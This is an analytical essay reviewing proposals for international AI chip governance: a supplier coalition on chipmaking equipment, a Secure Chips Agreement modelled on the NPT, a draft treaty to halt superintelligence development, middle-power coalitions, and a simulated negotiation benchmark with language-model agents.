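*Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from obtaining chipmaking equipment. A group limited to countries that make the equipment could agree on a control list much faster than the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States and the Netherlands took a step in this direction with an unpublished deal in January 2023, and South Korea's 2024 amendment lets it join controls agreed on by a few countries.

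CoCom is the closest precedent. Its members also decided by consensus, but they were all American allies facing a common opponent, and each could veto another's request to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar dropped that veto. Its members tell one another about some of the licences they refuse, but another member may still allow the sale. A new group could take the middle course of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. Compliance would still depend on national officials, which was also a problem for CoCom, as the Toshiba Machine case showed.

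Allies could object that they would bear most of the cost, through lost sales to China and Chinese retaliation. Supporters could answer that allies already bear much of this cost, because Washington claims authority over their machines and the MATCH Act would push them further. A group would at least let them help write the list. Whether membership is worthwhile for allies depends on what the United States would give up. If BIS could still apply its own rules to a member that voted against a control, membership would add little to the consultations allies already have. Exempting members under American law would make joining much more attractive, but Congress is currently moving in the opposite direction.

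### The Secure Chips Agreement

The remaining members of such a group could also use their control of the supply chain to reward safe behaviour. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if they regulated the training of the most powerful models. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards and check that countries applied them.

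The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under its Article III, members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor the material. Belfield argues that chips suit this kind of treaty even better. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in AI chip production have one to three. A country also cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.

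The plan has four phases:

- Producers, sellers and resellers record each advanced chip and each change of owner in a registry.
- A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip disappears, and auditors inspect at random.
- New chips carry security features, which could include location verification.
- Suppliers withhold large quantities of chips from countries outside the agency's safeguards.

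The first three phases resemble measures that the US government is now considering for its own export controls. The fourth changes their purpose by making access depend on how a country regulates AI instead of on its relations with China or its investments in the United States. The controls would cover only the most advanced AI chips, which Belfield and colleagues had estimated at less than 1% of high-end chips.

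Belfield suggests that the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That now looks like too few. In the alleged diversion cases, chips passed through server makers and small cloud companies, so a registry without those companies would not track chips at the point where most of the known smuggling began.

Taiwan would be essential to the agreement, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent, since the IAEA monitors Taiwan's reactors even though Taiwan is not a member. American companies import most of their AI chips from Taiwan, so the rule would formally apply to the United States as well. Belfield's plan builds on American reporting requirements for large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The United States would have to restore similar requirements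 before it could credibly ask other countries to adopt them.

Belfield answers three objections to the agreement. The first two are that it would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains. Belfield replies that existing controls already encourage both. Belfield also considered diversion small, but Epoch AI's later estimate of how many chips have reached China undermines that view. The third objection is that the agreement might increase tension with China. Belfield replies that current controls shut China out of the most advanced chips, whereas the agreement would give it a way to regain access.

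The remaining objection, that the agreement would be unfair, is harder to answer. Critics of the NPT object that it lets some states keep weapons it denies to others, and buyers such as Saudi Arabia could make the same complaint about chips. Belfield replies that countries can regain access by complying, and that critics must compare the agreement with export controls that are likely to continue anyway. This reply is persuasive if the agency applies the same test to everyone. If supplier countries could overrule its findings, importers' access would still depend on political conditions, though different ones.

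### Agreements to halt dangerous AI development

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that such systems could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make them safe. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, later based the plan in *The Closing Window* on it.

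The draft limits training by the total number of operations a run uses:

| Size of training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the ban's threshold. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the same scale.

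No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At peak speed, an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. They would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one (10^24 ÷ 1.6 × 10^16 ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds). Real training runs more slowly, so a small hidden cluster would take longer. However, someone with 100 such clusters could reach the upper limit in about a week if they could split the work efficiently. This possibility is one reason for the research restrictions that Barnett's plan adopted from the draft.

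Producing countries would accept the chip tracking that Barnett describes and apply export controls to chips and to the machines that make them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to own a few thousand processors. Host countries would have to open even a stock that small to inspection, though they could still use it.

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement. Other states could join later if they had significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", a description that would fit Taiwan and the Netherlands. The council would have few members so that it could change the rules quickly. Taiwan and South Korea would still have a good case for seats from the beginning, because the system would rely on their factories and probably cut their sales.

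Neither great power is close to accepting such a treaty, as Scher and colleagues concede. They also acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create some new risks of authoritarian control. They argue that governments would not accept a 10% risk of extinction from any other technology, and that a text should be ready in case leaders change their minds. The first argument will persuade only readers who think the risk is that high, and experts disagree about that. The second holds even for people who are unsure, because drafting a treaty takes very few resources.

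Barnett warns of another weakness: governments that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips before the treaty, and may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Diplomatic or economic pressure might work on a few small holdouts, but not on several countries that each held enough chips to train a dangerous model.

### Coalitions of middle powers

The last group of proposals would let third countries act without either great power. But the joint bargaining Liu recommends would be hard to sustain, because the obvious members have not always treated one another as partners.

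Countries that might form a coalition of chip suppliers have had trade disputes with one another, as when Japan restricted exports of chip materials to South Korea in 2019. More recently, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU have each negotiated separate tariff terms with Washington, so each has something to lose by joining the others. One defection could be enough to break the coalition. If South Korea left, Washington could buy memory but would still lack EUV machines, and the remaining members would face full US retaliation.

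A coalition could reduce this problem by asking for less, such as six months' confidential notice of new controls. This would be a small concession for Washington but could matter a great deal to a Dutch toolmaker or a Malaysian data centre. The conditions for leverage are easiest to meet when a demand matters far more to the side making it than to the other side. Members would not need inspectors, because each could see from its own trade data whether the others had kept supplying.

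Middle powers already cooperate when the agreement binds only themselves, as with the EU's common control entries and the arbitration arrangement that replaces the WTO's Appellate Body for its participants, though these also include China. Some European governments are also trying to combine their industrial strengths. At a Paris conference that ended on 3 December 2026, eight companies, including ASML, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, pledged joint projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). ASML and Mistral plan to build computing capacity in Europe, and other companies will set up chip design centres.

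Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, justified the effort by noting that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, which is roughly the low end of the usual price range for a single cluster of 100,000 processors. Such projects may reduce Europe's dependence in some areas, but they do not yet give it much bargaining power.

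### A simulated negotiation

Since nobody has tried most of these agreements, some researchers have turned to simulation. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the roles of governments and companies. Each model received a dossier, drawn from public records, on its actor's past behavior. It could propose a joint action to another actor, explaining what its own actor offered and wanted in return.

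One case study used 13 of these agents to replay the American chip controls of October 2022. In one exchange, the agent for American chipmakers persuaded the agent for the US government to adjust the performance limits instead of just tightening them. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both the American and Chinese sides. When the researchers instructed the agents to form coalitions across that divide, 37 of 72 did so.

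The absence of coalitions between the two sides is unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen actors can form 78 pairs. If two of the actors were Chinese, for example, 22 of those pairs would join a Chinese actor with a non-Chinese one, and random matching would have produced about 22 such coalitions out of 77. The agents clearly had a strong tendency to stay on their own side. But language models are trained on a great deal of writing that describes the two countries as rivals, and the dossiers describe the same rivalry, so the result may show only that the models reproduced it.

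The second result also does not show that half of all attempts at a US–China agreement would succeed, because the agents were following an instruction. Le and colleagues attribute the contrast to that instruction. The 77 coalitions are not independent tests, since the same 13 agents formed all of them.

The method also did worse than a simpler one on a test with known answers, which asked whether past policies had helped or harmed particular actors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single model that saw all the evidence scored 0.77, while separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages. These scores do not measure coalitions, and public records contain little about private negotiations, where governments would probably make their first offers on chips. Real governments have crossed the line that the agents avoided, for example in their 2025 trade deal.
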